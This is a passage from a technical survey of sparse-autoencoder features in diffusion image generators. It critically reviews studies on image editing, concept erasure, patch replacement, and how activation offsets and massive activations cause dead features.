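For each edit, the researchers measured the LPIPS distance from the unedited image and the CLIP similarity to the prompt describing the desired result. At the same LPIPS distance, SAE features brought the image closer to that prompt than neurons did in eight of the nine categories. They also did better than a baseline that transferred the block's whole update inside the outlines, without an SAE. But this baseline was still highly effective, and the SAE edits approached it as more features were transferred at full strength. This is expected, because all the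 features together add up to the update, apart from the reconstruction error. The SAE's advantage is that it lets the user transfer only part of the difference. This advantage may depend on the model, since Yeung and colleagues found no clear advantage over a plain difference of average activations on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Deleting objects was the exception. In a common failure, the object moved to another part of the picture. One likely reason is that the edit weakens the object only inside its old outline, so the generator can still form it elsewhere.

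To change objects, the method mostly selected features from up.0.0, the block associated with local details. To change colour, material, background or style, it mostly selected features from up.0.1. An SAE on a single block may therefore suit some kinds of edit but not others.

RIEBench tests what features do. It isn't a practical editing method, because it has to generate an image with the desired content before it can choose the features, and someone who wants a red dress in an image usually has only the words "red dress".

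### Painting with groups of features

*Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, published in 2025 by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes Paint with Ember, an interface in which a user paints concepts onto a 16×16 canvas and SDXL Turbo turns the canvas into an image. The concepts come from an SAE trained on down.2.1, the block associated with composition. The SAE has 10,240 features, with an average of 10 active per position.

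Hundreds of features are active across a typical image, too many to paint with one at a time. The tool therefore groups features that occur together in an image, using non-negative matrix factorisation. If $V$ is the table of feature activations, with one row for each of the 256 positions, the method approximates it as

$$V \approx U H$$

where $U$ and $H$ contain no negative numbers. Each row of $H$ describes a group as a weighted mix of features, and each column of $U$ records how strongly one group is present at each position. Painting or dragging a concept changes $U$. Changing the weights in $H$ alters the concept itself, for example by making a sailing boat look more like a large ship. Goodfire found that three to eight groups usually gave the most intuitive division of an image. It calls these groups "factors", but they are groups of SAE features from one image, and need not match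 anything the generator itself represents.

The groups are useful for painting a cat's head, for example, because no single feature in the dictionary represents a whole one. The dictionary has separate features for cat eyes, fur around the face and close-up views, and painting with a suitable blend of them produces a cat. Painting with only the strongest feature in that blend produces a different and rather strange creature. A user who searched for a single "cat head" feature would wrongly conclude that the SAE had missed the concept.

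Other features represent actions, and their effect depends on what surrounds them. Painting a feature for hands held to the face in distress onto a monkey makes it raise its paws to its face. Painting a fighting feature between two animals makes them face each other and bare their teeth. These examples suggest that later layers process the added direction in context rather than paste in a fixed image. However, they are selected demonstrations, and Goodfire reports no success rate. Goodfire restricted text prompts in the public version to style because the prompt and the painted activations could conflict in unintuitive ways.

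### Finding a direction from a text description

Xu and colleagues developed D-Scope to choose a feature directly from a short description, without first labelling the dictionary or generating a target image. For each feature, the method finds the 64 images with the highest activation at any one position and cuts out a small patch around that position. SigLIP 2, a network that represents images and text in the same space, converts each patch into a vector. If $e_{ij}$ is the vector for patch $j$ of feature $i$, scaled to length 1, and $a_{ij}$ is the feature's activation there, the feature's visual summary is

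$$v_i = \text{normalise}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{64} a_{ij}\,e_{ij}\Big)$$

Direct retrieval converts the description into a vector $t(q)$ and picks the feature whose summary is most similar. For "red dress", this can return a feature for dresses of any colour. Contrastive retrieval subtracts the vector for a reference description, such as "dress", and searches with $t(q) - t(q_{\text{base}})$, which should point mostly towards the colour. At every denoising step, the method then adds the selected feature's decoder direction inside an outline of the dress.

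The researchers tested this on 100 changes in ten contexts each, for a total of 1,000 cases. The changes include turning a wooden chair into a metal one, making straight hair curly and opening a closed umbrella. In half the contexts, the original prompt specifies a conflicting property, such as a green dress when the request is for a red one. They measured the gain as the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the edited region and the description, and used LPIPS to measure the change outside that region.

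For comparison, they computed a "dense" direction by generating two images from the same noise, one with the original prompt and one with the desired prompt, and subtracting their average activations in the region. This direction uses information that D-Scope doesn't have. The table also includes results for generating a new image from the desired prompt. All values are multiplied by 1,000, and the averages cover 15 SAE dictionaries.

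| | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, new prompt | 37.9 | 36.4 | 39.3 |
| Gain, dense direction | 38.8 | 29.0 | 34.8 |
| Gain, contrastive retrieval, best dictionary | 33.4 | 22.6 | 30.0 |
| Gain, contrastive retrieval, average | 30.6 | 19.9 | 28.4 |
| Gain, direct retrieval, average | 21.8 | 17.9 | 19.8 |
| Outside change, new prompt | 393 | 290 | 421 |
| Outside change, dense direction | 147 | 60 | 219 |
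| Outside change, best dictionary | 166 | about 55 | 242 |

With the best dictionary, one retrieved direction achieved 86% of the dense direction's gain on SANA-Sprint and SANA, and 78% on Nitro-1-PixArt. The averages over all the dictionaries were 79% on SANA-Sprint, 82% on SANA and 69% on Nitro-1-PixArt. The SANA results used dictionaries trained on SANA-Sprint, so the directions kept much of their effect in a model that needs more denoising steps. Colour and texture were easier to change than shape or state.

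These gains are hard to interpret because the researchers tried ten steering strengths for every case and reported the one with the highest gain. Some of that gain would appear even for a direction with no useful effect. If ten independent scores vary around zero, the highest is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above it. Scores at neighbouring strengths are not independent, so the effect here is probably smaller. Testing a randomly chosen direction in the same way would have given a useful baseline. The researchers also chose the dense direction's strength this way, but the selection can still distort the ratio between the two gains. If the true gains were 20 and 30 and the selection added 5 to each, the ratio would rise from 67% to 71%.

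The same network, SigLIP 2, chooses the feature and its strength and scores the result. A direction can therefore pass all three stages by producing something SigLIP 2 associates with a red dress, even if a person would not accept it as one. Contrastive retrieval is still better than direct retrieval by this measure, with a higher gain in all 45 comparisons.

Larger gains did not consistently mean more precise edits. Compared with direct retrieval, contrastive retrieval reduced the change outside the region for 14 of the 15 dictionaries on Nitro-1-PixArt, but increased it for all 15 on SANA. On both SANA models, the dense direction had a higher gain than the best dictionary and also changed less outside the region. For one feature, doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the outside change without improving the edit. Choosing a strength only for its effect on the target may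 therefore cause more change elsewhere in the image.

### Erasing styles and objects with SAeUron

Erasing a concept normally means changing the generator's weights until it no longer produces that concept. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) instead suppress features while the generator runs, without changing its weights. They used the UnlearnCanvas benchmark's version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is fine-tuned to draw 20 kinds of object in 50 styles. They used one SAE on the block up.1.1 for objects and another on up.1.2 for styles. Each SAE has 20,480 features and was trained on data from all 50 denoising steps.

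To find the features for a concept $c$, they compare average activations on images with and without it. Let $\mu(i,t,D)$ be the average activation of feature $i$ at step $t$ on a dataset $D$. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

$$\text{score}(i,t,c) = \frac{\mu(i,t,D_c)}{\sum_j \mu(j,t,D_c)} - \frac{\mu(i,t,D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu(j,t,D_{\neg c})}$$

If a feature accounts for 6% of all activation on cat images and 0.5% on other images, it scores 0.055. A feature that accounts for 8% on both sets of images scores zero, however strongly it fires. The method selects the features with the highest scores, one per step for each style and an average of 1.9 for each object.

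While the generator runs, the method rescales a selected feature wherever its activation is above the average for that step. The multiplier is

$$m = \gamma_c\,\mu(i,t,D_c)$$

with a negative setting $\gamma_c$. Suppose the feature averages 2 on images of the concept and its current activation is 3. With $\gamma_c = -5$, the new value is $-5 \times 2 \times 3 = -30$. This is the case from earlier, where the edit subtracts eleven times the feature's contribution. Cywiński and Deja describe the average as a normalisation, but the formula multiplies by it, so the same $\gamma_c$ has a much greater effect on a feature with large activations than on one with small activations.

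They report keeping the SAE's reconstruction error, but in a later description of the method, the edited reconstruction alone replaces the activation. The difference could matter because the SAE for objects leaves 18% of the variance unexplained.

Classifiers provide three scores. The first is the percentage of images in which the classifier no longer recognises the erased concept, even though the prompts include it. The other two are the classifier's accuracy on the remaining concepts of the same kind and on concepts of the other kind. Erasing a style, for example, should not change other styles or objects. SAeUron scored 96.8%, 98.7% and 98.1% when erasing styles, and 84.2%, 90.1% and 76.8% when erasing objects, so removing an object often damaged the style as well.

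Styles were also easier to suppress than objects. A setting of $\gamma_c = -1$ worked for every style, whereas objects needed individual settings from −1 to −30. In another experiment, which suggests why, Cywiński and Deja found that disabling the style block almost completely removed the style, but disabling the object block left the objects visible, though degraded. Much of the information about an object must therefore reach the image through other parts of the network, which an SAE on one block can't suppress directly.

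The SAE erases styles well only if it was trained on them. When the researchers trained it on only 25 of the 50 styles, it erased 99.8% of the styles in its training data but only 51.0% of the others. A user who wants to remove a concept that nobody anticipated when training the SAE should expect a result closer to 51.0%.

Xu and colleagues also tried erasing styles with general-purpose SAEs trained on a broad set of captions. They suppressed a single feature for each of ten styles, kept the reconstruction error, and selected the dictionary that erased the most while keeping at least 90% accuracy on other styles and on objects. The erasure score was 53.8% on SANA-Sprint and 44.0% on Nitro-1-PixArt, compared with 3.5% and 1.2% when they suppressed a feature for the wrong style. Suppressing the right feature clearly affects the intended style but does not reliably remove it. On SANA-Sprint,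 it worked well for mosaics and had little effect on neon lines, while on Nitro-1-PixArt the reverse was true.

### Supervised features

An ordinary SAE isn't trained to put all of "horse" into one feature. If it spreads the concept over ten features and the score selects only two for removal, the other eight remain. Supervised variants add a term to the training loss that uses labels to tie each concept to a chosen feature.

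SAEmnesia does this for diffusion models, assigning each concept to a single feature. According to Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, it erased objects in 94.7% of images, compared with 87.2% for SAeUron, and preserved other objects and styles better. The same study adapts guided SAEs, a supervised method from language models. These preserved other content very well, with scores of about 96%, but erased the target in only 78.1% of images. (The study's figures for SAeUron differ by a few percentage points from the original ones.)

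Labels make a feature easier to find and use, but they also make it weaker evidence about the activations. If an SAE trained without labels learns a horse feature, that is some evidence that horses form a distinct pattern in the activations. When the training loss requires a horse feature, finding one shows only that the SAE could learn to recognise horses from the activations. Supervised methods also need a list of concepts in advance, whereas much of the appeal of SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody listed.

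### Side effects of strong suppression

The three UnlearnCanvas scores don't measure whether an image looks normal. If suppressing horses turns part of the picture into a grey blob, the classifier no longer detects a horse, so the erasure counts as a success. Cassano and colleagues examined whether images still look normal after edits with SAeUron, SAEmnesia, guided SAEs and the SDXL Turbo SAE of Surkov and colleagues. The first two methods rescale the code, and the other two add a decoder direction at positions where the feature is active.

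They recorded activations with and without suppression and measured how many individual values, and how many activation vector lengths, fell outside the generator's original distribution. For each method, they set the suppression strength to the median of the settings it used across objects. To count visible artefacts, they used Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, to check whether each image contained a blob that did not match its surroundings, was mostly one flat colour, or showed a faint ghostly shape.

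| Method | Values outside the distribution | Lengths outside the distribution | Images with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| Guided SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

Without suppression, Qwen2-VL found artefacts in 2% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1% from SDXL Turbo. Normal activation vectors had lengths of around 100, while some altered ones reached 1,000. The study's text gives the share of SDXL Turbo values outside the distribution as about half, which doesn't match its figure of 83.7%, but either would be a large shift.

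The four methods don't show a close relationship between unusual activations and damaged images, although one is plausible because the later layers never had to process such activations during training. Guided SAEs moved nearly all the vector lengths out of the normal range but had the fewest artefacts. The SDXL Turbo SAE moved three times as many values out of range as SAeUron, but its artefact rate was only four points higher. Whether later layers respond to a change probably matters more than how far the activation moves, but these measures don't separate these two effects.

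The artefact rates appear to be too low. Eighteen people also judged 150 of the images. They found artefacts in 90.7% of the SAEmnesia images by majority vote, whereas Qwen2-VL flagged 39.5%. On the unmodified images, people found no artefacts, while Qwen2-VL flagged artefacts in 10%.

In the researchers' examples with horses, suppression strong enough to remove the horse also spoiled the image, while weaker suppression left the horse partly visible.

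### Replacing patches instead

Cassano and colleagues propose using the SAE only to locate the object. A position counts as part of the object if any of its selected features is above that feature's average activation for the denoising step. The method then replaces the activation at that position with one copied from a random position outside the object, taken from the same image at the same step:

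$$x'_{h,w} = \begin{cases} x_{h',w'} & \text{if the object is at } (h,w) \\ x_{h,w} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a horse covers 60 of the 256 positions. The method fills those 60 with activations copied from the surrounding grass and sky, and later layers turn the mixture into a continuous background. The method has no edit strength to tune, and the generator itself produced all the activations. If the object covers the whole grid, there is nothing to copy, so the method uses random noise instead.

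The method also replaces positions next to the detected ones, because information about the object spreads into its surroundings. With SAeUron's features, adding a margin of one position raised the erasure score from 49.1% to 85.4%. Copying from the nearest position outside the object worked less well than copying from a random one (59.5% versus 77.8% in one comparison), probably because the nearest positions still contain traces of the object.

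The next table shows each method's scores before and after the change from suppression to patch replacement.

| Features from | Target erased | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2% → 85.4% | 85.6% → 81.1% | 74.1% → 86.6% | 57.0% → 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% → 91.4% | 91.4% → 91.9% | 88.5% → 98.0% | 49.8% → 15.5% |
| Guided SAE | 78.1% → 94.0% | 96.1% → 96.1% | 95.6% → 95.9% | 43.1% → 22.5% |
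| SDXL Turbo SAE | 13.9% → 14.4% | 85.6% → 86.1% | not measured | 61.0% → 8.0% |

Patch replacement made artefacts much rarer in every case, and on Stable Diffusion the erasure scores stayed similar or improved. In 1,183 comparisons with SAEmnesia suppression, people preferred patch replacement 75% of the time and suppression 4% of the time. They rated both images as bad in another 20% of comparisons.

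The improvement varied greatly between objects. With SAeUron's features, the artefact rate fell from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds and from 74.5% to 5.9% for bears. For dogs it fell only from 56.9% to 52.9%, and for humans it stayed at 31.4%. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the SAE detects each object. If the features detect only part of a dog, the method replaces only that part, and the result may look worse than either a whole dog or an empty background.

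On SDXL Turbo, neither method erased objects. The classifier failed to recognise the target in about 14% of images, but it also failed to recognise about 14% of the objects that were supposed to remain. A method that did nothing to the target would therefore be expected to get an erasure score of about 14%. The choice of block may explain the failure. Cassano and colleagues used up.0.1, which mainly affects colour and texture, so a horse could still be recognisable after the edit even if every replacement patch was normal. RIEBench selected features for objects mostly from up.0.0.

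Nudity erasure also needs to be checked alongside image quality, because a body-part detector finds little in a badly damaged image. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 743 detections of exposed body parts on a standard set of 4,703 images. SAEmnesia reduced this to 47 by suppressing one feature, but 98% of the resulting images had artefacts, so the count makes suppression alone look more selective than it is. Patch replacement reduced the count to 27 and the artefact rate to 39.7%. With SAeUron's features, patch replacement was slightly worse at removing nudity, with 21 detections compared with 18.

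Patch replacement keeps individual activations normal, but their arrangement may not be. In SDXL Turbo, an activation also contains information about its position in the grid, so a patch copied from the top of the image may carry the wrong position information to its new location. The researchers found that the distribution of replacement patches closely matched that of all patches. That comparison treats patches separately, so it would not detect a normal patch in the wrong place.

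SalUn erases a concept by fine-tuning the parts of the generator most relevant to it. On the same object benchmark, it erased 86.9% of targets and preserved 96.4% of other objects and 99.6% of styles. Guided SAEs with patch replacement, which leave the generator's weights unchanged, erased 94.0% of targets but preserved slightly less. Their main advantage is that a user can see which positions the method will change.

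### Why detecting a concept is not enough to control it

Detection uses the SAE's encoder, while steering uses its decoder direction, and the encoder and decoder need not match. A feature can be a good detector if its value is higher when the concept is present than when it is absent, but steering requires a decoder direction that contains what the generator uses to draw the concept and little else.

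Suppose the factors for a jellyfish and for blue water have perpendicular directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ of length 1. Because the two often occur together, the SAE has learned the decoder direction $d = 0.8\,w_1 + 0.6\,w_2$, but its encoder reads only $w_1$ and so detects jellyfish perfectly. For an image with both factors at strength 1, subtracting $d$ once leaves

$$w_1 + w_2 - d = 0.2\,w_1 + 0.4\,w_2$$

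Subtracting $d$ once leaves a fifth of the jellyfish factor, $w_1$, but also removes more than half of the water factor, $w_2$. Subtracting $5d$ gives $-3\,w_1 - 2\,w_2$, which makes both factors strongly negative and the activation about two and a half times as long as the original. The edits have these effects even though the detector detected the jellyfish correctly throughout.

Even if a feature's direction is perfect, the right strength for an edit depends on how later layers respond, and the feature's activation gives only limited guidance about that. Detection needs only a yes or no at each position, so moderate errors in the activation often don't matter. Xu and colleagues found that one feature of SANA-Sprint ranked images with nudity above images without it 98% of the time, on 118 images they had not used to choose the feature. That result alone is no reason to expect that subtracting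 the feature would cleanly remove nudity.

A feature may also respond to a concept without helping to produce it. Image layout, for example, can be read from activations in places where changing it has little effect. Other positions and later cross-attention layers may also supply the same content again. Xu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why their edits spread outside the target region. They select a feature by the patches that activate it, but how far its effect spreads depends on what its decoder direction adds to the generator's activations.

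Cassano and colleagues conclude that sparse features are not inherently suitable as controls. Their evidence is strongest for erasing objects with large negative multipliers, which takes the edit far beyond anything in the SAE's training data. It is weaker for moderate edits, such as adding a texture, and they did not measure artefacts for styles, which needed much less suppression. The success of patch replacement also doesn't show that SAE features are especially good detectors, because the study doesn't compare them with a segmentation network or a simple classifier trained on the same activations, which could supply the outline too.

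## Constant offsets and very large activations

Editing and erasing both need features that respond to what an image shows. An SAE may learn few such features if its input contains a large constant offset. The same training recipe can therefore work on one network and fail on another. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) trained SAEs with identical settings on several networks. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure.

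### Why an offset silences features

Before training, the encoder weights $w_i$ of each feature are a random vector of length 1, and the biases are zero. If $\mu$ is the offset, which is the average activation, the value that the encoder computes for feature $i$ has two parts:

$$w_i\cdot x = \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift is the same for every input, and only the signal depends on what the input contains.

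Suppose one channel always has the value 1,000 and all the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The signal then has a standard deviation of about 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on the large channel has a shift of 10 and fires on every input, while one with a weight of −0.01 has a shift of −10 and never fires. Whether a feature fires depends on the input only if its weight on the large channel is within about 0.004 of zero. With 1,152 channels, random weights are typically about 0.03 in size, so just over a tenth of the features start in that range.

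The dead features get no gradient, and at first those that always fire mostly learn to reproduce the offset.

### Predicting how many features die

Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the offset with the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each channel. The dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector is approximately normal, with a standard deviation equal to the fixed vector's length divided by $\sqrt d$. Across features, the shifts therefore have a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt d$, while the signals have a standard deviation of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt d$. The number of dimensions cancels out of the comparison, and so does the number of channels that make up the offset. One channel with an average of 1,000 has the same effect as ten with an average of 316.

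Under ReLU, a feature is dead if even its largest signal is too small to lift it above zero. Among 100,000 draws from a normal distribution, about one exceeds the average by $C = 4.26$ standard deviations. A feature whose shift is further below zero than that will probably never fire in a test on 100,000 activations. The predicted share of such features is

$$P(\text{dead under ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

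where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

Under TopK, a feature also has to be among the $k$ highest of all $n$. When $\gamma$ is large, nearly the same $k$ features have the highest values on every input, because their shifts are the largest. The cut-off is then close to the shift that only $k$ features exceed, which is $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$ standard deviations above zero. This gives

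$$P(\text{dead under TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

For $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42. The table shows what the two formulas predict before any training.

| $\gamma$ | Dead under ReLU | Dead under TopK, 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

The TopK column includes the features that ReLU already keeps at zero, and its formula is accurate only when $\gamma$ is above about 3. By symmetry, the ReLU column also gives the share of features that start out positive on every input. At $\gamma = 15$, 39% of features are never positive, 39% are always positive, and the sign of the other 22% depends on the input. Using a million test activations instead of 100,000 makes little difference. It raises $C$ to 4.75 and lowers the ReLU figure at $\gamma = 8$ from 30% to 28%.

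### Testing the prediction

On synthetic activations with a known $\gamma$, the measured death rates closely matched the ReLU formula and, when $\gamma$ was above 3, the TopK formula. The results were the same whether $\gamma$ was changed through the average or the standard deviations.

They then tested 454 layers from 19 models of text, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of dead features at the start of training was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK. This means that layers with a higher $\gamma$ tend to have more dead features, but the predicted percentages can still be wrong. In some layers of the protein model ESM3, for example, the ReLU formula predicted too many dead features because the signals had more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. In one of these layers, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations above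 average, enough to activate many features that the formula counts as dead.

Only one of the 19 models was an image generator, the diffusion transformer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. It contributed 37 of the 454 combinations (8%), so the overall correlation would have been similar even if the formulas had worked badly for it. The inputs were also small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The study does show directly that feature death occurs in this model. At layer 4, 61.4% of the features were dead before training, and removing the offset reduced this to zero.

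Simon and colleagues normalise each activation before computing $\gamma$, because a few very long activations can greatly increase $\|\sigma\|$. Normalising doesn't change which features are highest, since it scales all of an activation's feature values by the same factor. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, skipping normalisation reversed the correlation between $\gamma$ and feature death, to −0.61. Activations in a many-step generator also differ in scale between denoising steps, so an unnormalised $\gamma$ could make the offset look milder than it is.

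### Why training is slow to repair the damage

The shifts would disappear if the learned centre that the SAE subtracts from each activation moved to $\mu$. In Simon and colleagues' synthetic experiments, the centre covered 99% of the distance to $\mu$ within about 200,000 training steps when $\gamma$ was 5 or less. At $\gamma = 20$, it covered about 90% after 2 million steps. When $\gamma$ was 30 or more, it had covered only 50% to 70%, and between 75% and 90% of the features were still dead.

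The centre moves slowly because the weights adapt first. A change to a weight has an effect proportional to the size of the input, while a change to the centre has the same effect whatever the input. The features therefore quickly learn to reproduce the offset, leaving little error to move the centre. At $\gamma = 20$, the centre covered 99% of the distance within about 120,000 steps when all the weights were frozen, but only 87% after a million steps of normal training.

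The absolute size of the offset also matters. One layer of AlphaFold3 and one of ESM3 both had a $\gamma$ of about 15 and started with about 98% of their features dead. The average activation had a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% were still dead in AlphaFold3, compared with 83% in ESM3.

Features that are sometimes positive but never among the top $k$ recover more easily. Once the always-active features have learned the offset, their values start to fall, and other features can enter the top $k$. But the same fall can push some features below zero, and then only a change in the centre can revive them. At layer 37 of Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of features that were positive but never selected fell by 79 percentage points, while the share that were never positive rose by 76. After 100,000 steps, the centre had moved less than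 0.3% of the way to $\mu$.

The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues only partly helps. It applies ReLU before it uses the dead features, so features that are never positive still get no gradient. It mainly helps by keeping some of the other features from falling below zero. In a middle layer of ESM3, it reduced the share of dead features from about 75% to about 25%. Starting the centre at the middle of the activations kept that share near zero throughout training.

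### Massive activations in diffusion transformers

Diffusion transformers have an obvious source of large offsets. In *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations*, Gan, Tu and colleagues (2025) found massive activations, values about 100 times the median, in a few fixed channels of PixArt, SD3, SD3.5 and Flux. They appear at every patch of every image, in channels 154 and 1446 in Flux and only in channel 676 in SD3.5. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a U-Net, had none. That may help explain why Surkov and colleagues had no dead features on SDXL Turbo, another U-Net. The recipe they followed may also have helped, because it starts the SAE's centre near the middle of the activations.

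The large values seem to come from the gates that multiply each block's output, since the gates peak in the same channels. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* reports that in SD3, the value in the largest channel stayed near 150 across 1,000 prompts but grew steadily as the noise fell. The size of the offset therefore depends largely on the timestep and hardly on the prompt.

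A few huge channels do not guarantee a large $\gamma$, because $\|\sigma\|$ also depends on the other channels. In Flux, the two massive channels had averages of 40.7 and −31.6, which together give $\mu$ a length of about 51. If each of the other 3,070 channels had a standard deviation of 0.3, $\gamma$ would be roughly 3, and the TopK formula would predict that around 80% of 8,192 features start out dead. If the standard deviation were 1, $\gamma$ would be below 1, and the formula would predict that few features start out dead. A plot of massive activations is therefore a reason to measure $\gamma$, but is not enough to tell whether $\gamma$ is large.

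### Whether the large channels contain anything useful

If massive activations contained no information about the image, an SAE could leave those channels out. Gan and colleagues conclude that they contain little, partly because their values vary little between patches relative to their averages. In SD3.5, the massive channel had an average of −44.5 and a spread of 0.5, whereas the tenth-largest channel had an average of −0.2 and a spread of 2.4.

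Other evidence comes from matching points between images, such as the beaks of two different birds. For a point in one image, the method picks the patch in the other whose activation has the highest cosine similarity to the activation at that point. With raw Flux activations, 29.9% of the matches were correct. Applying the model's own timestep-dependent normalisation raised this to 65.3%, and setting the remaining large channels to zero raised it to 67.1%. An offset harms matching because it makes all activations point in similar directions. If the shared part is three times as long as the rest, two activations with nothing else in common still have a cosine similarity of 0.9.

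These results show that the large channels mask the others, but the large channels may still carry information. Variation relative to the mean is a poor measure of information, because adding 1,000 to every value in a channel would make it look uninformative without changing what it encodes. In Flux, one of the two massive channels had a spread of 8.5, compared with 3.2 for the tenth-largest channel. Most of the improvement in matching also came from rescaling, and removing channels added only 1.8 percentage points.

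*Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* argues that the channels help the model produce fine detail. The researchers set them to zero after a single layer of SD3 and let the remaining blocks run as usual. The images kept their objects, colours and layout but lost texture and small parts such as eyes and hair. CLIP scored the altered image as a better match for the prompt than the original 51.2% of the time, so the content had hardly changed. HPSv2.1, a model that predicts human preferences, rated the altered image higher only 2.8% of the time. This score measures general appeal, so the evidence for the claim about detail comes mainly from the example images. The later blocks may also have partly restored the missing values, which would make the effect on content look smaller.

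Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*. They ranked channels by the absolute value of their average and set the highest-ranked ones to zero at every layer and step of five models, three of them versions of Flux. Image quality and agreement with the prompt both fell sharply, while removing the same number of low-ranked channels had little effect.

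That experiment is weak evidence that the channels represent content, because removing a constant could also break the model. The normalisation layers divide each activation by its overall spread, which the massive channels can dominate. If the shared part is three times as long as the rest, removing it multiplies the normalised values of all the other channels by about 3.2. The later layers would then receive inputs unlike any in training.

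Two other experiments provide better evidence. In FLUX.2-klein, Turri and colleagues used only the 12 highest-ranked channels to divide the patches of each image into two groups. The group with the higher values overlapped with the main subject, with an average intersection over union of about 0.5 at the best layer, compared with about 0.2 for the lowest-ranked channels. They also generated two images from the same noise with different prompts and copied the values of 12 channels from the first run into the second. The second image moved towards the first prompt but kept much of its own content. A constant offset cannot explain this, because copying a value that is the same in both runs changes nothing.

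The transferred content does not necessarily come from massive channels as Gan and colleagues define them. Flux has only two channels that meet their criterion, so the other ten or so in a set of 12 may be ordinary channels that vary more with the image. Turri and colleagues also copied channels in the part of the model that processes the prompt, which could account for some of the effect. The studies are therefore compatible, since a few channels can have a large constant component that depends mainly on the timestep, while smaller variations in those or neighbouring channels represent what the image shows.

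Subtracting the average is therefore safer for an SAE than deleting the channels, because it removes only the constant part and keeps all the variation, some of which may matter. Rescaling also keeps the variation, but it changes how much an error in each channel counts during training. Normalising each activation separately is less useful, because the massive channels remain larger than the others. In Simon and colleagues' tests on ESM3, this normalisation reduced the dead features to about 20%, but the SAE recovered fewer known biological concepts than one trained without it.

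### An audit of 150 dictionaries

Xu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on image generators. They trained 150 SAEs on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. The SAEs covered five layers, three designs (L1, TopK and JumpReLU) and five ways of preparing the input. Two of these five start the SAE's centre at the mean of the activations or at their geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. They counted a feature as in use if it fired during the last 256,000 training tokens.

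The table shows some of the TopK results, all with $k = 64$.

| Model and layer | Explained variance | In use, uncentered | In use, mean | In use, geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint, 2 | 0.9956–0.9958 | 17.7% | 35.0% | 97.9% |
| SANA-Sprint, 14 | 0.9635–0.9649 | 78.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| SANA-Sprint, 26 | 0.8527–0.8537 | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, 2 | 0.9997 | 1.5% | 7.4% | 6.5% |
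| Nitro-1-PixArt, 14 | 0.9721–0.9731 | 65.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, 26 | 0.9428–0.9451 | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |

At layer 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt, the uncentered SAE explained 99.97% of the variance with about 276 of its 18,432 features. This score is possible partly because of how Xu and colleagues calculate explained variance. They pool the values from all channels and measure how far they vary around a single overall average, whereas the usual formula measures how far each channel varies around its own average. A channel that always has the value 150 therefore adds a great deal to the pooled variance if most other channels are near zero, but adds nothing to the usual variance.

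Suppose an SAE ignores its input and always returns the average activation $\mu$. The usual explained variance is then zero. If the channel averages themselves average to about zero, the pooled version is

$$\text{EV}_{\text{pooled}} = 1-\frac{\|\sigma\|^2}{\|\sigma\|^2+\|\mu\|^2} = \frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}$$

with $\gamma$ measured on the raw activations. At $\gamma = 15$, this useless SAE would score 0.9956. At $\gamma = 58$, it would score 0.9997.

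The Nitro SAE may have learned much more than the average, but we can't tell how much from its score. If its errors average to zero, the usual explained variance equals $1-(1+\gamma^2)(1-\text{EV}_{\text{pooled}})$. A pooled score of 0.9997 would then correspond to 0.98 at $\gamma = 8$, 0.93 at $\gamma = 15$ and 0.73 at $\gamma = 30$.

The offset can't be the whole explanation, because starting the centre at the mean raised the share of features in use to only 7.4%. The activations at this layer may also vary mainly in a few directions. A small set of features would then be enough to reconstruct them, and the others would rarely be among the top 64. Simon and colleagues found this pattern in the early layers of several other networks. Xu and colleagues' figures don't show how much each cause contributes.

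The few features in use cannot have been very selective. With 64 of about 276 active on each patch, the average feature fired on 23% of patches. The uncentered JumpReLU SAE on the same layer was even less selective. It used about 55 features, with an average of 51 active on each patch, yet it scored 0.9993.

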